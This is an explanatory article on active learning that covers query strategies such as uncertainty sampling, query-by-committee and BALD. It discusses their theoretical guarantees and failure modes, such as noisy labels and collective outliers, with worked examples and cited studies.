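# Active learning: how a learner chooses its queries, and how the choice biases what it learns

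## What an active learner does

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses the examples it learns from. In ordinary supervised learning, people collect examples, attach the right answer (the *label*) to each, and fit a model to the result. An active learner starts with mostly unlabeled examples. It requests labels one or a few at a time, and uses the labels it already has to choose its next request, or *query*. The goal is to match the accuracy of *passive learning*, which picks examples at random, with far fewer labels. Statisticians study much the same problem under the name "optimal experimental design", while educators use "active learning" to mean a family of teaching methods, as Settles notes in *Active Learning Literature Survey* (2009).

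Using fewer labels is worthwhile because labelling data often takes far more work than collecting it. Settles cites an estimate that marking the phonemes (the individual speech sounds) in one minute of recorded speech takes nearly seven hours. ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million labelled images, took 48,940 annotators in 167 countries more than two years, according to Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*. Researchers call the person or system that supplies the labels an *oracle*. The oracle is usually a person because experts who judge well often struggle to explain the features or logic behind their judgments, so a program has to learn from the judgments themselves (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

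### The query loop

Most active learners work from a *pool*, a collection of unlabelled items available all at once. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes a scheme that many methods share. The version below writes out the scoring and the stopping rule.

1. Pick a few items from the pool at random and get their labels.
2. Fit a model to all the labels so far.
3. Score every item still in the pool by how useful its label is likely to be. The scoring rule is the *acquisition function*. A common choice gives the highest score to the item closest to the model's current boundary between the classes.
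4. Query the item with the highest score. Some learners draw an item at random instead, with better odds for higher scores.
5. Add the new label to the training set and return to step 2. Stop when the labelling budget runs out.

Methods differ almost entirely in step 3. The fitting in step 2 is usually ordinary supervised learning, which treats examples the learner chose exactly like examples drawn at random. The learner starts with a random selection because it has no model to score with until it has some labels.

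Settles illustrates the loop with 400 artificial points in a plane, 200 from each of two round clouds whose centres lie four standard deviations apart. He fitted a logistic regression, a model that here draws a straight boundary and gives each point a probability of belonging to either class. It classified 70% of the remaining points correctly after training on 30 random labels, and 90% after training on 30 labels from near its own boundary. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of active learning, because the 70% looks like the result of an unlucky draw. A vertical line midway between the clouds would get about 98% right, and 30 random points ought to be enough to find something close to it. The gain was smaller in his other example, where the model had to tell baseball posts from hockey posts in a set of 2,000 messages from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. After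 30 queries the active learner had an accuracy of 81% and the passive one 73%, averaged over ten splits of the data, and the active learner stayed ahead throughout the first 100 labels.

### Pools, streams and invented queries

In the *stream* setting, items arrive one at a time, so the learner has no pool to rank. It decides whether to request each item's label as the item arrives, and sees only the labels it requests. Langford's *Active Learning* treats this as the basic form of the problem. The stream setting suits a device with too little memory or processing power to search a large collection, but the learner may pass over an item and never see a better one.

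A learner can also make up its own items and ask whether they belong to the category. Such a question is called a *membership query*, and it saves the learner from waiting for a useful item to turn up. Baum and Lang's *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* describes one method. The learner starts with one positive and one negative example, so a boundary must cross the straight line between them. It asks about the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats, with each answer halving the uncertainty about where the crossing lies. It then searches close by in the same way to find more points on the same flat boundary. Once it has as many points as the data have dimensions, it can calculate the whole boundary with simple algebra.

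The method did very well when the oracle was a computer program. Baum and Lang used it to reproduce artificial neural networks with up to 200 inputs. On two of these problems, standard training ran for 150 hours and got stuck on solutions that fitted only 90% of the training data, while the query method reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half.

In 1992, Baum and Lang used people as the oracle for queries about handwritten digits. An image halfway between a 5 and a 7 doesn't look like anything in particular, and Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, describe people giving very inconsistent answers about such images. Bary (2015), in *Learning Using Local Membership Queries*, gives the fullest later account, which describes a different procedure. According to Bary, Baum and Lang had expected people to make errors if they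 typed a label for each flashed image, so they let people scan through the images with a mouse and click on one that seemed "right at the edge of recognizability".

On this task, the resulting classifiers did worse than three standard methods that learned from ordinary examples. They also did worse than a baseline that used no human answers and placed the boundary halfway between the two starting images, at right angles to the line joining them. They beat only a randomly tilted boundary through the same midpoint.

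Bary thinks many researchers went too far in concluding that invented queries are useless in practice, and the details of the experiment support her. The algorithm had the strange task of finding the exact point where a 5 turns into a 7, and a designer could easily have it ask a more natural question. It also didn't use further ordinary examples, which the algorithms it was compared with had. One remedy is to restrict what the learner can invent. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade, 2012) lets it ask only about items that differ in a few places from a real one. A doctor may not be able to make sense of a patient record that an algorithm wrote from scratch, but can probably understand a real record with two or three entries changed.

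The difficulty also depends on who or what answers. Settles describes a "robot scientist" that designed its own experiments on yeast, mixing a growth medium, adding a mutant strain and recording whether the strain grew. Its choices cut the cost of materials a hundredfold compared with random experiments, and threefold compared with always running the cheapest one. An unusual yeast experiment yields a result as readily as an ordinary one. Researchers still build learners that query people, too. *Learning Phonotactics from Linguistic Informants* (Breiss, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes one that works out which sound sequences a language allows by selecting or inventing an item, then asking a speaker for a yes-or-no judgment.

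### Hypotheses and uncertainty

To compare ways of choosing queries, we need to know exactly how a label helps the learner. Suppose each item is a number between 0 and 1, and items are negative below some unknown cut and positive at or above it.

The *hypothesis class* is the set of candidate rules the learner chooses from. Here it contains every rule of the form "positive from $w$ upwards, negative below", one for each possible cut $w$. The *version space* is the part of the class that agrees with every label so far. A negative label at 0.3 and a positive label at 0.7 leave only the rules with cuts between those two numbers.

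The *posterior* is the learner's probability distribution over hypotheses after seeing the data. It gives the plausibility of each hypothesis, while the version space only lists those consistent with the data. If all cuts were equally likely at the start and the labels contain no mistakes, the posterior in the example is flat between 0.3 and 0.7 and zero elsewhere. If the labels could be wrong, cuts outside that range would keep some probability.

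The learner's goal is a rule with low *risk*, which is the rule's average loss over the population on which people will use it. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, risk is the error rate. For example, if the items are spread evenly over the line from 0 to 1 and the true cut is at 0.5, a rule that cuts at 0.6 has a risk of 0.1, because it misclassifies the tenth of the items between the two cuts.

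*Entropy* measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ it equals

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit; a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47. The same arithmetic applies to labels. With the flat posterior between 0.3 and 0.7, the label at 0.5 is a fair coin and carries 1 bit. The label at 0.34 is positive only if the cut lies in the lowest tenth of the range, so on average it carries 0.47 bits. At 0.2 the learner already knows the answer, and the label carries nothing.

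### Finding a cut with twenty labels

The cut on a line is the standard demonstration of how many labels a learner can save by choosing its queries. Suppose first that the labeled points are drawn at random and the target error is at most $\varepsilon$. Consider the stretch just to the right of the true cut that holds a share $\varepsilon$ of the population. One label from inside this stretch keeps the learner from placing its cut beyond the far end. The chance that $m$ random labels all miss the stretch is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, or roughly $e^{-\varepsilon m}$, which falls to about 5% at $m = 3/\varepsilon$. The same holds on the left. Passive learning therefore needs a number of labels proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, which is on the order of a million labels for an error of one in a million.

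Now suppose an active learner draws a million items with hidden labels and puts them in order, so that the labels form a run of negatives followed by a run of positives. The learner queries the middle item. If it is positive, everything to its right is also positive, so the learner searches the left half next. If it is negative, the learner searches the right half. It then repeats this on the items that remain. The change from negative to positive could occur in 1,000,001 places, and twenty answers can distinguish $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ places, so twenty queries always suffice. Dasgupta points out that, in general, this binary search needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ labels, while passive learning needs about $1/\varepsilon$. The active learner saves only on labels, because it still has to collect the million items.

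Random labels do so badly here because most of them repeat what the learner could already infer. Once the version space has shrunk to a thousandth of the line, 999 random labels in 1,000 fall outside it. Labelling the middle item of the version space always gives a full bit of information. Freund, Seung and colleagues, in *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, analyse the same task as a "high-low game" and show that a learner that picks a cut at random from the version space has an expected error of one third of that space's width. The error therefore shrinks like $2^{-m}$ after $m$ queries at the midpoint, but only like $1/m$ after $m$ random labels.

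This case is easy partly because the labels have no noise, which is often untrue of real problems. If the oracle answered the first query wrongly, the search would move into the wrong half of the line and never leave it. One wrong label among a million would hardly affect a passive learner.

The hypothesis class is also correct, because some cut classifies every item correctly. Suppose instead that the positives form a band in the middle of the line, with negatives on both sides. Binary search queries the middle item, finds it positive, and searches left until it finds the left edge of the band. Every label it receives agrees with a single cut. It never queries an item to the right of the middle, so it never finds the negatives there.

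Finally, there is only one boundary to find. Freund and colleagues give an example with two, in which half the items come from one line and half from another, and each line has its own unknown cut. A learner that queries only the first line can gain a full bit of information from each query. But it learns nothing about the second line, where a cut picked at random from the version space is wrong a third of the time, so the overall error never drops below one in six. A learner can therefore keep gaining information about the hypotheses without its error on the population approaching zero, even with perfect labels and a correct class.

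The guarantee doesn't extend from a line to a plane. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (2024) notes that, without assumptions about how the data are distributed, choosing queries is no better than labeling random points for learning straight-line boundaries in two dimensions. Zhu adds that proofs of savings as large as binary search's mostly concern simple hypothesis classes and mild noise.

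In binary search on a sorted line, the best query is the middle point. Images, documents and people's opinions have no such middle, so the learner needs another way to choose its queries. Choosing queries also biases the data. Binary search's twenty labels cluster around the cut, so they are not representative of the population they came from. Dasgupta regards this sampling bias as the most fundamental challenge of active learning.

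## Uncertainty sampling and query-by-committee

When a pool has no midpoint to query, the learner can use its fitted model, which gives every item a probability for each class. The learner queries the item whose probabilities are least decisive. With two classes, this is the item whose probability of being positive is closest to 0.5. Lewis and Gale (1994) named this method *uncertainty sampling* in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. They used it to sort newswire stories into categories, and in the best case, which was not typical, it cut the number of stories that people had to label by a factor of 500.

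### Three scores for uncertainty

With three or more classes, a model can be uncertain in different ways. Let $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge p_3 \ge \ldots$ be its class probabilities for one item, sorted from largest to smallest. Researchers mostly use one of these scores:

- *Least confidence* is $1 - p_1$, the model's own estimate of the chance that its best guess is wrong. The learner queries the item with the highest value.
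- *Margin* is $p_1 - p_2$, the gap between the best guess and the runner-up. The learner queries the item with the smallest value.
- *Entropy* is the $H$ defined earlier, applied to all the class probabilities. The learner queries the item with the highest value.

With two classes, $p_2$ is just $1 - p_1$, so all three scores depend only on how far $p_1$ is from 0.5, and they rank the pool identically. With three classes they can disagree:

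| Item | Class probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.07 |
| B | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.57 |
| C | 0.55, 0.225, 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.325 | 1.44 |

If the pool holds only A and B, margin picks A, while least confidence and entropy pick B. If it holds only A and C, least confidence and margin pick A, and entropy picks C.

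Margin makes most sense when the goal is a low error rate, because a label can only reduce errors if it changes the model's best guess somewhere. For item A, a tiny shift in the probabilities would change the best guess. Entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over unlikely classes, which can raise it a lot when there are many of them. Suppose a model gives one class a probability of 0.6 and divides the other 0.4 evenly among a hundred classes. The entropy is about 3.6 bits, although no other class comes close to the best guess. An exact tie between two classes has an entropy of only 1 bit.

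Least confidence is convenient when a label has many parts. A ten-word sentence in which each word can take one of five tags has $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, possible labelings, and least confidence needs the probability of only the most likely one. Settles reports that least confidence works well for models that extract names and facts from text. Uncertainty sampling can also be used with models that don't produce probabilities. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an item by looking at the most similar labelled items, can use the share of neighbours in each class instead.

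### Querying the item nearest the boundary

A *support vector machine* separates two classes with the straight boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest training items on either side. It gives an item's distance from the boundary rather than a probability, so the natural query is the item closest to the boundary. In *Support Vector Machine Active Learning with Applications to Text Classification*, Tong and Koller (2001) developed active learning for these classifiers and justified it by how a query affects the version space.

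The argument depends on a symmetry between items and hypotheses. If all boundaries pass through the origin, a hypothesis is a vector $w$ of length 1, which classifies an item $x$ by the sign of $w \cdot x$, and the hypothesis class is the surface of a sphere. A label for $x$ eliminates every hypothesis on one side of the plane $w \cdot x = 0$. The version space is the part of the sphere that no label has eliminated.

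If all items have the same length, the distance from a hypothesis $w$ to the slice made by an item $x$ is proportional to $|w \cdot x|$, and so is the distance from $x$ to the boundary of $w$. A support vector machine maximises the smallest of these distances over the labelled items, so its hypothesis is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the version space. An unlabelled item near its boundary makes a slice that passes near this centre, so either answer should remove about half of the version space.

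How close the query comes to halving the version space depends on the shape of that space. If it is long and tapers to a point, the largest ball that fits inside it sits near the wide end, and a slice through the ball's centre can leave very unequal pieces. The argument also requires a straight boundary that fits all the labels perfectly, since otherwise the version space is empty.

### Polling several hypotheses

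A support vector machine estimates the middle of the version space from a single hypothesis, whereas *query-by-committee* uses several. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky pointed out in *Query by Committee* (1992) that for most models nobody can calculate how evenly an item would split the version space, because training produces only one consistent hypothesis. They proposed drawing an even number of hypotheses at random from the version space and querying an item that half of them classify as positive and half as negative. The larger this committee, the closer its vote comes to the true split. If the true split is even, the item's label gives a full bit of information.

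They analysed the method for the cut on a line and for the *perceptron*, which classifies an item by the sign of a weighted sum of its features. With random items, the information in each new label shrinks towards zero, and the error falls as an inverse power of the number of labels. With a committee, the information per query levels off at a positive value, and the error falls exponentially. However, until there were many labels relative to the number of weights in the perceptron, a committee of two had nearly the same error as random sampling.

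Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, studied the two-member committee in more detail. Their learner works on a stream:

1. Take the next unlabelled item, which arrives at random from the population.
2. Draw two hypotheses at random from the posterior and let each classify the item.
3. If they agree, discard the item. If they disagree, request the label and drop every hypothesis that contradicts it.
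4. Stop after a long enough run of discarded items, and classify new items with a hypothesis drawn at random from those that remain.

The number of consecutive discards required before the learner stops grows slowly with the number of queries it has made. For a target error of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, a learner that has made 20 queries stops after about 1,030 discards in a row.

If a share $F$ of the posterior classifies an item as positive, two hypotheses drawn independently from the posterior disagree about it with probability $2F(1-F)$. That is 50% for an even split and about 2% for a 99-to-1 split. A learner that queries when the two disagree therefore tends to choose informative items without calculating $F$.

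The committee also solves the earlier problem of the two lines, where a learner could query one line forever and neglect the other. If the cuts still possible on a line span a width $v$, two of them drawn at random disagree about a random item from that line with probability $v/3$. So once the learner has narrowed the possible cuts on one line to a hundredth of its length and has learned nothing about the other, it queries the other line a hundred times as often.

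The expected error on that line is also $v/3$, and this equality holds in general. If the true hypothesis is itself a draw from the posterior, the chance that one random hypothesis misclassifies an item equals the chance that two random hypotheses disagree about it. The learner's query rate therefore estimates its current error, which is why a long run of discards is a safe signal to stop. Queries also become harder to find as the learner becomes more accurate. At an error of one in a million, the learner has to examine about a million items to find the next one worth labeling.

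### What the committee guarantees

Freund and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Let $d$ be the *VC dimension* of the hypothesis class, which is the size of the largest set of items that the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for cuts on a line. Let $g$ be a number of bits such that the expected information from the next query always exceeds $g$, whatever the earlier queries and answers were. If $d$ is finite and $g$ is above zero, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the learner stops with an error below $\varepsilon$ after fewer than

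$$\frac{10(d+1)}{g}\,\ln\frac{4m_0}{\delta}$$

labels. Here $m_0$ is a limit on the number of unlabelled items it examines, and it grows roughly like $d/(g\varepsilon)$, apart from logarithmic factors. Because the label count depends only on the logarithm of $m_0$, extra accuracy is cheap. With $d = 10$, $g = 0.672$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is about 3,700 labels for an error of 1% and about 4,500 for an error of 0.01%. The second target requires up to 13 billion unlabelled items, though.

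The proof uses the fact that the information in the labels of $m$ random items grows at most like $d \log m$, because a class of finite VC dimension soon makes most labels predictable. The information from $n$ queries grows at least in proportion to $gn$. Since the queries are a subset of the random items, they can't contain more information than the whole set. The gaps between queries must therefore keep getting longer, until one is long enough to stop the learner.

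The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the truth lies in the hypothesis class, every label is correct, and the learner can draw exactly from its posterior. The prior (the probabilities the learner gives hypotheses before it sees any labels) can be somewhat wrong. If it never understates the probability of a set of hypotheses by more than a constant factor, the number of unlabelled items the learner examines grows by about the square of that factor, but the learner needs only a few more labels. Freund and colleagues left noisy labels and the agnostic case as open problems.

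The assumption about $g$ has to be proved separately for each kind of problem. The value of 0.672 bits applies, in any number of dimensions, to an artificial problem in which the position of the boundary is part of each item. The proof for perceptrons is harder and requires both the items and the prior to be close to uniform. The learner must also first use random labels to confine the possible weight vectors to a cone. If $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between the cone's axis and its edge, the guaranteed information per query contains a factor of $\alpha^{5d}$. For $\alpha = 0.9$ and 20 dimensions, the guarantee drops to about 0.00002 bits, far too little to promise any saving in practice. For the guarantee to remain useful as the number of dimensions rises, the cone has to get narrower, so the learner must already be fairly accurate from random labels.

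### Larger committees and their votes

Few practical models allow exact draws from the posterior. Settles lists several ways to build an approximate committee. One is *bagging*, which trains each member on a different random resample of the labelled data. Another is *boosting*, which trains members in turn and gives more weight to the items that earlier members got wrong. Researchers don't agree on the best committee size, but two or three members have often worked well.

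With more than two members, the learner needs a measure of disagreement. *Vote entropy* treats the shares of the vote as probabilities. If $V(y)$ of the $C$ members vote for class $y$, the score is

$$-\sum_y \frac{V(y)}{C}\log_2\frac{V(y)}{C}.$$

In a committee of four, a 2–2 vote scores 1 bit, a 3–1 vote scores 0.81 and a unanimous vote scores 0.

Vote entropy ignores how confident the members are. Suppose a committee of two gives an item probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 of being positive. The vote is split and scores a full bit, exactly as it would if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01. An alternative is the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far each member's probabilities are from the committee's average:

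$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_y P_c(y)\log_2\frac{P_c(y)}{\bar P(y)}.$$

$P_c$ is the distribution of member $c$ and $\bar P$ is the average over all members. The near-tie scores 0.0003 bits and the sharp conflict scores 0.92 bits.

A committee is more work to run than a single model, and it isn't always better. Bloodgood (2018), in *Support Vector Machine Active Learning Algorithms with Query-by-Committee versus Closest-to-Hyperplane Selection*, found that the nearest-to-boundary rule did better than both bagged and boosted committees on text data in which one class was much rarer than the other.

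### Items with random labels

A model may predict a probability of 0.5 because it has seen too few labels or because the example itself is ambiguous. If half of all annotators would call a message a complaint and half wouldn't, even a perfect model gives it a probability of 0.5, and uncertainty sampling gives it the highest possible score. Labels for similar messages don't lower that score, so the learner can use up its labeling budget on them without improving.

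These labels are also almost useless when the split is only close to even. It takes on the order of 10,000 labels to tell whether the probability of a positive label is 0.51 or 0.49, yet a wrong guess adds only two percentage points to the learner's error on such items.

Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, call this behaviour "noise-seeking". They consider any learner that requests a label whenever it can't tell which side of 0.5 the true probability is on. For every sufficiently large number of labels $B$, they construct a problem on which such a learner ends with an error at least on the order of $1/B$ above the best possible. Labelling randomly chosen points reduces the error at the same rate in the example of the cut on a line, so the exponential saving disappears on these problems.

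Zhu and Nowak's algorithm avoids the trap because it can abstain. For each item it keeps a range of plausible values for the probability of a positive label. With a tolerance of 0.05, it queries an item whose range is 0.40 to 0.58, because the answer is unclear and might matter. It abstains without a query if the range is 0.47 to 0.52, because any answer would be close to a coin flip. A range of 0.60 to 0.80 needs no query because positive is already the best guess. On the problems where the other learners fail, this algorithm gets within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best possible error, with a number of labels that grows only as a power of the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. The basic version assumes that the learner's model class contains the true probabilities, but Zhu and Nowak also extend it to cases where that assumption fails.

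Query-by-committee can also favor items with noisy labels, depending on how it measures disagreement. When all the members assign an item a probability near 0.5, small accidental differences split the vote, and vote entropy is high. But the average divergence stays close to zero because the members' probabilities are nearly the same. Mutual information distinguishes noise from model uncertainty in the same way.

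### Outliers that come in groups

An item can lie close to the boundary but be unlike anything else in the pool, so its label helps the learner little with other items. Settles describes a remedy called *information density*, which multiplies an item's uncertainty by its average similarity to the rest of the pool. An exponent on the similarity controls how much it counts. The learner then chooses a slightly less uncertain item in a crowded region over an isolated one.

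Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found a form of the problem that this remedy is unlikely to fix. They tested eight selection strategies, including least confidence, entropy and committee-like methods, on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. They used five models and four datasets, with pools ranging from about 4,000 questions with 20 possible answers to 900,000 questions with 1,842 possible answers. Each run began with labels for a randomly chosen 5% to 50% of the pool, then added 10% of the pool at a time and retrained the model after every batch.

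Active learning almost never beat random selection, and sometimes did worse. Least-confidence sampling had a slight advantage with one model on a small set of sports questions. Random selection may have been hard to beat partly because the later labels helped little, however the learner picked them. On VQA-2, a standard dataset with a pool of 400,000 questions, a model that started with half of the pool gained only 2% in accuracy from the other half.

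To find out what the methods had been selecting, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole labelled pool and recorded its confidence in the correct answer to each question throughout training. For 25–30% of the questions in the visual question answering datasets, confidence began low and stayed low. Mislabelled questions were too rare to explain this. Some of the low-confidence questions required the model to read text in the picture, such as "What is the first word on the black car?", and others needed outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning. Some had no single right answer, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things. The active learners picked a large share of these hard questions early and turned to easier ones only as the hard ones ran low, while random selection picked hard and easy questions in proportion to their numbers in the pool.

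Karamcheti and colleagues call these groups *collective outliers*. Information density helps with an isolated outlier, but not with a group that makes up a quarter of the pool, because its members have many similar neighbours. Most of these questions aren't noise, either. The word on the car is definite and a person can read it at a glance, but the models couldn't learn to, so they stayed uncertain.

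They then removed the hardest questions and reran the comparison. With half of the pool removed, active learning needed only a third to a half as many labels as random selection. The advantage was smaller when they removed 25% of the pool, and smaller still at 10%. This supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others. If outliers made up only 25–30% of the pool, removing 25% could have eliminated most of them, yet the advantage was larger when they removed half. They also ranked questions by the product of the model's average confidence and how much that confidence varied. This product can be low for a question that the model got right from the start, so the filter may have removed some easy, redundant questions too. A learner can't use this procedure in practice, because it requires a label for every question in the pool.

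### Overconfident models and committees that agree

Noise and outliers attract too many queries, while overconfidence makes the learner skip items it should ask about. Uncertainty sampling depends on the model's own probabilities, which can be badly *calibrated*, meaning that they don't match how often the model is right. A model might be 99% confident about items that it classifies correctly only 80% of the time.

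Uniform overconfidence doesn't change which items a two-class learner queries. If a model exaggerates all its log-odds by the same factor, every probability moves away from 0.5, but the item closest to 0.5 is still the closest. Overconfidence does harm when it is greater for some items than for others. Logistic regression bases its confidence on distance from the boundary, so it can be almost certain about an item unlike anything in its training set. Dasgupta describes a learner that ignores a whole group of items for this reason.

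Better estimates of uncertainty don't always help. Karamcheti and colleagues also tested methods based on *Monte Carlo dropout*, which runs a neural network several times with random parts switched off and averages the results. These methods didn't beat random selection either, which makes sense if the uncertainty estimates were accurate but were high for questions the network couldn't learn to answer.

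A committee offers some protection from a single model's mistakes if its members make different ones. When five members are each wrong on 10% of items in a two-class problem, all five will be wrong on one item in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but on one in ten if they make the same errors. The learner never queries items that all five get wrong, because the members agree on the label. Members trained on the same labels with the same method are more likely to make the same errors, and Settles mentions a method that deliberately builds committees with more diverse members.

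Diversity within one hypothesis class may not be enough. In the earlier example of a band of positives, the first answer leaves only cuts that classify everything to the right of the middle as positive. A committee of a thousand such cuts would unanimously misclassify the negatives on the right. The guarantee for query-by-committee excludes this case by assuming that the class contains the true hypothesis. A learner that can't assume this needs another source of queries, such as an occasional random item.

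### Recent work with neural networks

Despite its failures in visual question answering, active learning has a good record on simpler tasks. Karamcheti and colleagues cite successes in sorting documents by topic, recognising objects and digits, and finding names in text. More recent work suggests that the result also depends on how the network trains between queries. Jukić (2025), in *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, studied active learning with language models already trained on large amounts of unlabelled text. The usual way to adapt such a model to a new task is to update all its parameters, which can be unstable when there are few labels. Jukić instead froze the original parameters and trained a small number of new ones.

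This approach consistently beat full retraining when labels were scarce, and did especially well with active learning. It appeared to favour moderately difficult examples, and it kept the model's internal representations closer to their original state. In separate experiments on classifying questions, news topics and subjective statements, active learning worked much better when the model trained for longer and used a stopping rule that needs no extra labelled data.

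These results are encouraging for text classification, but the experiments changed the training method as well as the selection rule, so uncertainty sampling or committees alone don't account for the gains. The experiments also cover the kind of task on which active learning already had a good record. They don't show whether better training would help on a pool like the one in visual question answering, where the model can't learn a quarter of the items.

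## Choosing by mutual information: BALD and its variants

A label can be hard to predict because it is close to random or because the learner hasn't learned the right rule yet. Uncertainty sampling can't distinguish these cases, but a Bayesian learner can if it scores each query by how much the answer is likely to reveal about which hypothesis is true. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, built such a measure from Claude Shannon's work on entropy. He intended it for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision.

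Write $\theta$ for the hypothesis, $D$ for the labels so far and $y$ for the unknown label of an item $x$. The *expected information gain* from querying $x$ is

$$H[\theta \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[\theta \mid y, x, D]\big],$$

which is the entropy of the posterior now, minus the entropy the learner expects it to have after the answer. The average weights each possible answer by the probability the learner currently gives it.

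In the earlier example of the cut on a line, if the posterior is flat between 0.3 and 0.7, a query at 0.5 halves the range whatever the answer, so it gains 1 bit. A query at 0.34 has a one in ten chance of shrinking the range to a tenth, which gains 3.32 bits, and a nine in ten chance of leaving nine tenths of it, which gains 0.15 bits. Its expected gain is therefore 0.47 bits.

MacKay (1992) applied the idea to choosing training data in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*. He noted that the choice of queries doesn't depend on the loss function or on any later test of the learner. This is useful when the learner's purpose isn't known yet, but the information gained may not improve the predictions people care about. His criteria also assume that the hypothesis class contains the truth, which he thought might be their main weakness. In the earlier example of a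 band of positives, the expected information gain is exactly zero to the right of the middle, where the undiscovered negatives are.

### Measuring the answer instead of the hypothesis

The 0.47 bits above is also the entropy of the label at 0.34. This is no coincidence. The total uncertainty about a hypothesis and an answer together is the same in whichever order the learner finds them out:

$$H[y] + \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[\theta \mid y]\big] = H[\theta] + \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid \theta]\big].$$

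Moving one term from each side to the other gives

$$H[\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[\theta \mid y]\big] = H[y] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid \theta]\big].$$

The left side is the expected information gain. Both sides equal the mutual information between the hypothesis and the answer. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used the right side as their acquisition function:

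$$H[y \mid x, D] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid D}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big].$$

This method is called *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement*, or BALD. Its score is the *predictive entropy*, which is the learner's overall uncertainty about the label, minus a second term. That term is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the true hypothesis, averaged over the posterior. In the cut example, the cut determines every label, so the second term is zero and the score equals the predictive entropy.

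The two sides are equal, but the side that uses entropies over answers is much easier to compute. A yes-or-no answer has only two possible values, so its entropy takes one line of arithmetic. A hypothesis may have thousands of parameters, and estimating the entropy of a distribution over them from samples is prone to bias. In models with infinitely many parameters, that entropy isn't well defined.

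BALD also requires fewer posterior updates. A learner with 10,000 items in its pool and ten classes would need 100,000 trial updates to choose one query if it computed the entropy of the hypothesis after each possible answer. BALD needs only the current posterior, because it is calculated from what each hypothesis already predicts.

### Telling noise from ignorance

Suppose a learner can ask question A or question B. Every hypothesis gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 on A. The hypotheses disagree about B. Those holding half of the posterior probability give "yes" a probability of 0.95, and the rest give it 0.05.

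| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of "yes" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| Average entropy under a known hypothesis (bits) | 1 | 0.29 |
| BALD score (bits) | 0 | 0.71 |

Uncertainty sampling scores the two questions equally because it uses only the average probability. BALD chooses B, and calculating the posterior confirms its score. Before the question, each half of the hypotheses has a probability of 0.5, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which half contains the truth. Either answer to B raises the probability of one half to 0.95, which leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty. An answer to A doesn't change the probability of any hypothesis.

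BALD is closely related to query-by-committee. If the committee's members are draws from the posterior, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of their predictions from the committee's mean prediction is the BALD score for those draws. Houlsby and colleagues describe BALD with a sampled posterior as query-by-committee with a probabilistic measure of disagreement.

When every item is equally noisy, the correction for noise subtracts the same amount from every score and does not change the ranking. Some regression problems have this uniform noise, and maximising the predictive entropy works well on them. In classification, a label near a blurred boundary is usually noisier than one far from it, so the correction can affect the ranking.

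### The Gaussian-process version

Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD with *Gaussian-process classifiers*, which put a probability distribution over functions. An unknown function $f$ gives each item $x$ a score, and the item is positive with probability $\Phi(f(x))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. Each hypothesis is an entire function with infinitely many values, but only the value at the item being considered matters for BALD.

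After some labels, a standard approximation describes $f(x)$ by a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If $h(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability $p$, the BALD score is approximately

$$h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)\right) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+C^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2(\sigma^2+C^2)}\right), \qquad C=\sqrt{\frac{\pi \ln 2}{2}}\approx 1.04.$$

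When $\mu = 0$, the predicted probability is 0.5 whatever the variance. With a variance of 0.1, the learner has little uncertainty about the function's value at that item, and the score is 0.04 bits. With a variance of 10, the score is 0.69 bits. These two cases correspond to questions A and B, and the learner can calculate the score for every item in a pool.

A learner can use the same approach when only some of the parameters matter. It averages its predictions over the others before it computes the entropy under each hypothesis, so it treats uncertainty about them as noise.

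The comparison covered three artificial datasets, eight standard classification datasets and three datasets of preferences between pairs. The other methods included random selection, predictive entropy, committees of 2 and 100 members, the support vector machine rule of Tong and Koller, and methods that try to minimise expected error directly. BALD was the best or among the best on every dataset. Every other method needed more labels than BALD, on average, to reach 97.5% of the performance available from labelling the whole pool. The closest, an error-minimising method, needed a median of 1.4 more labels, but it took far more computing time and had the advantage of having access to the test items in advance.

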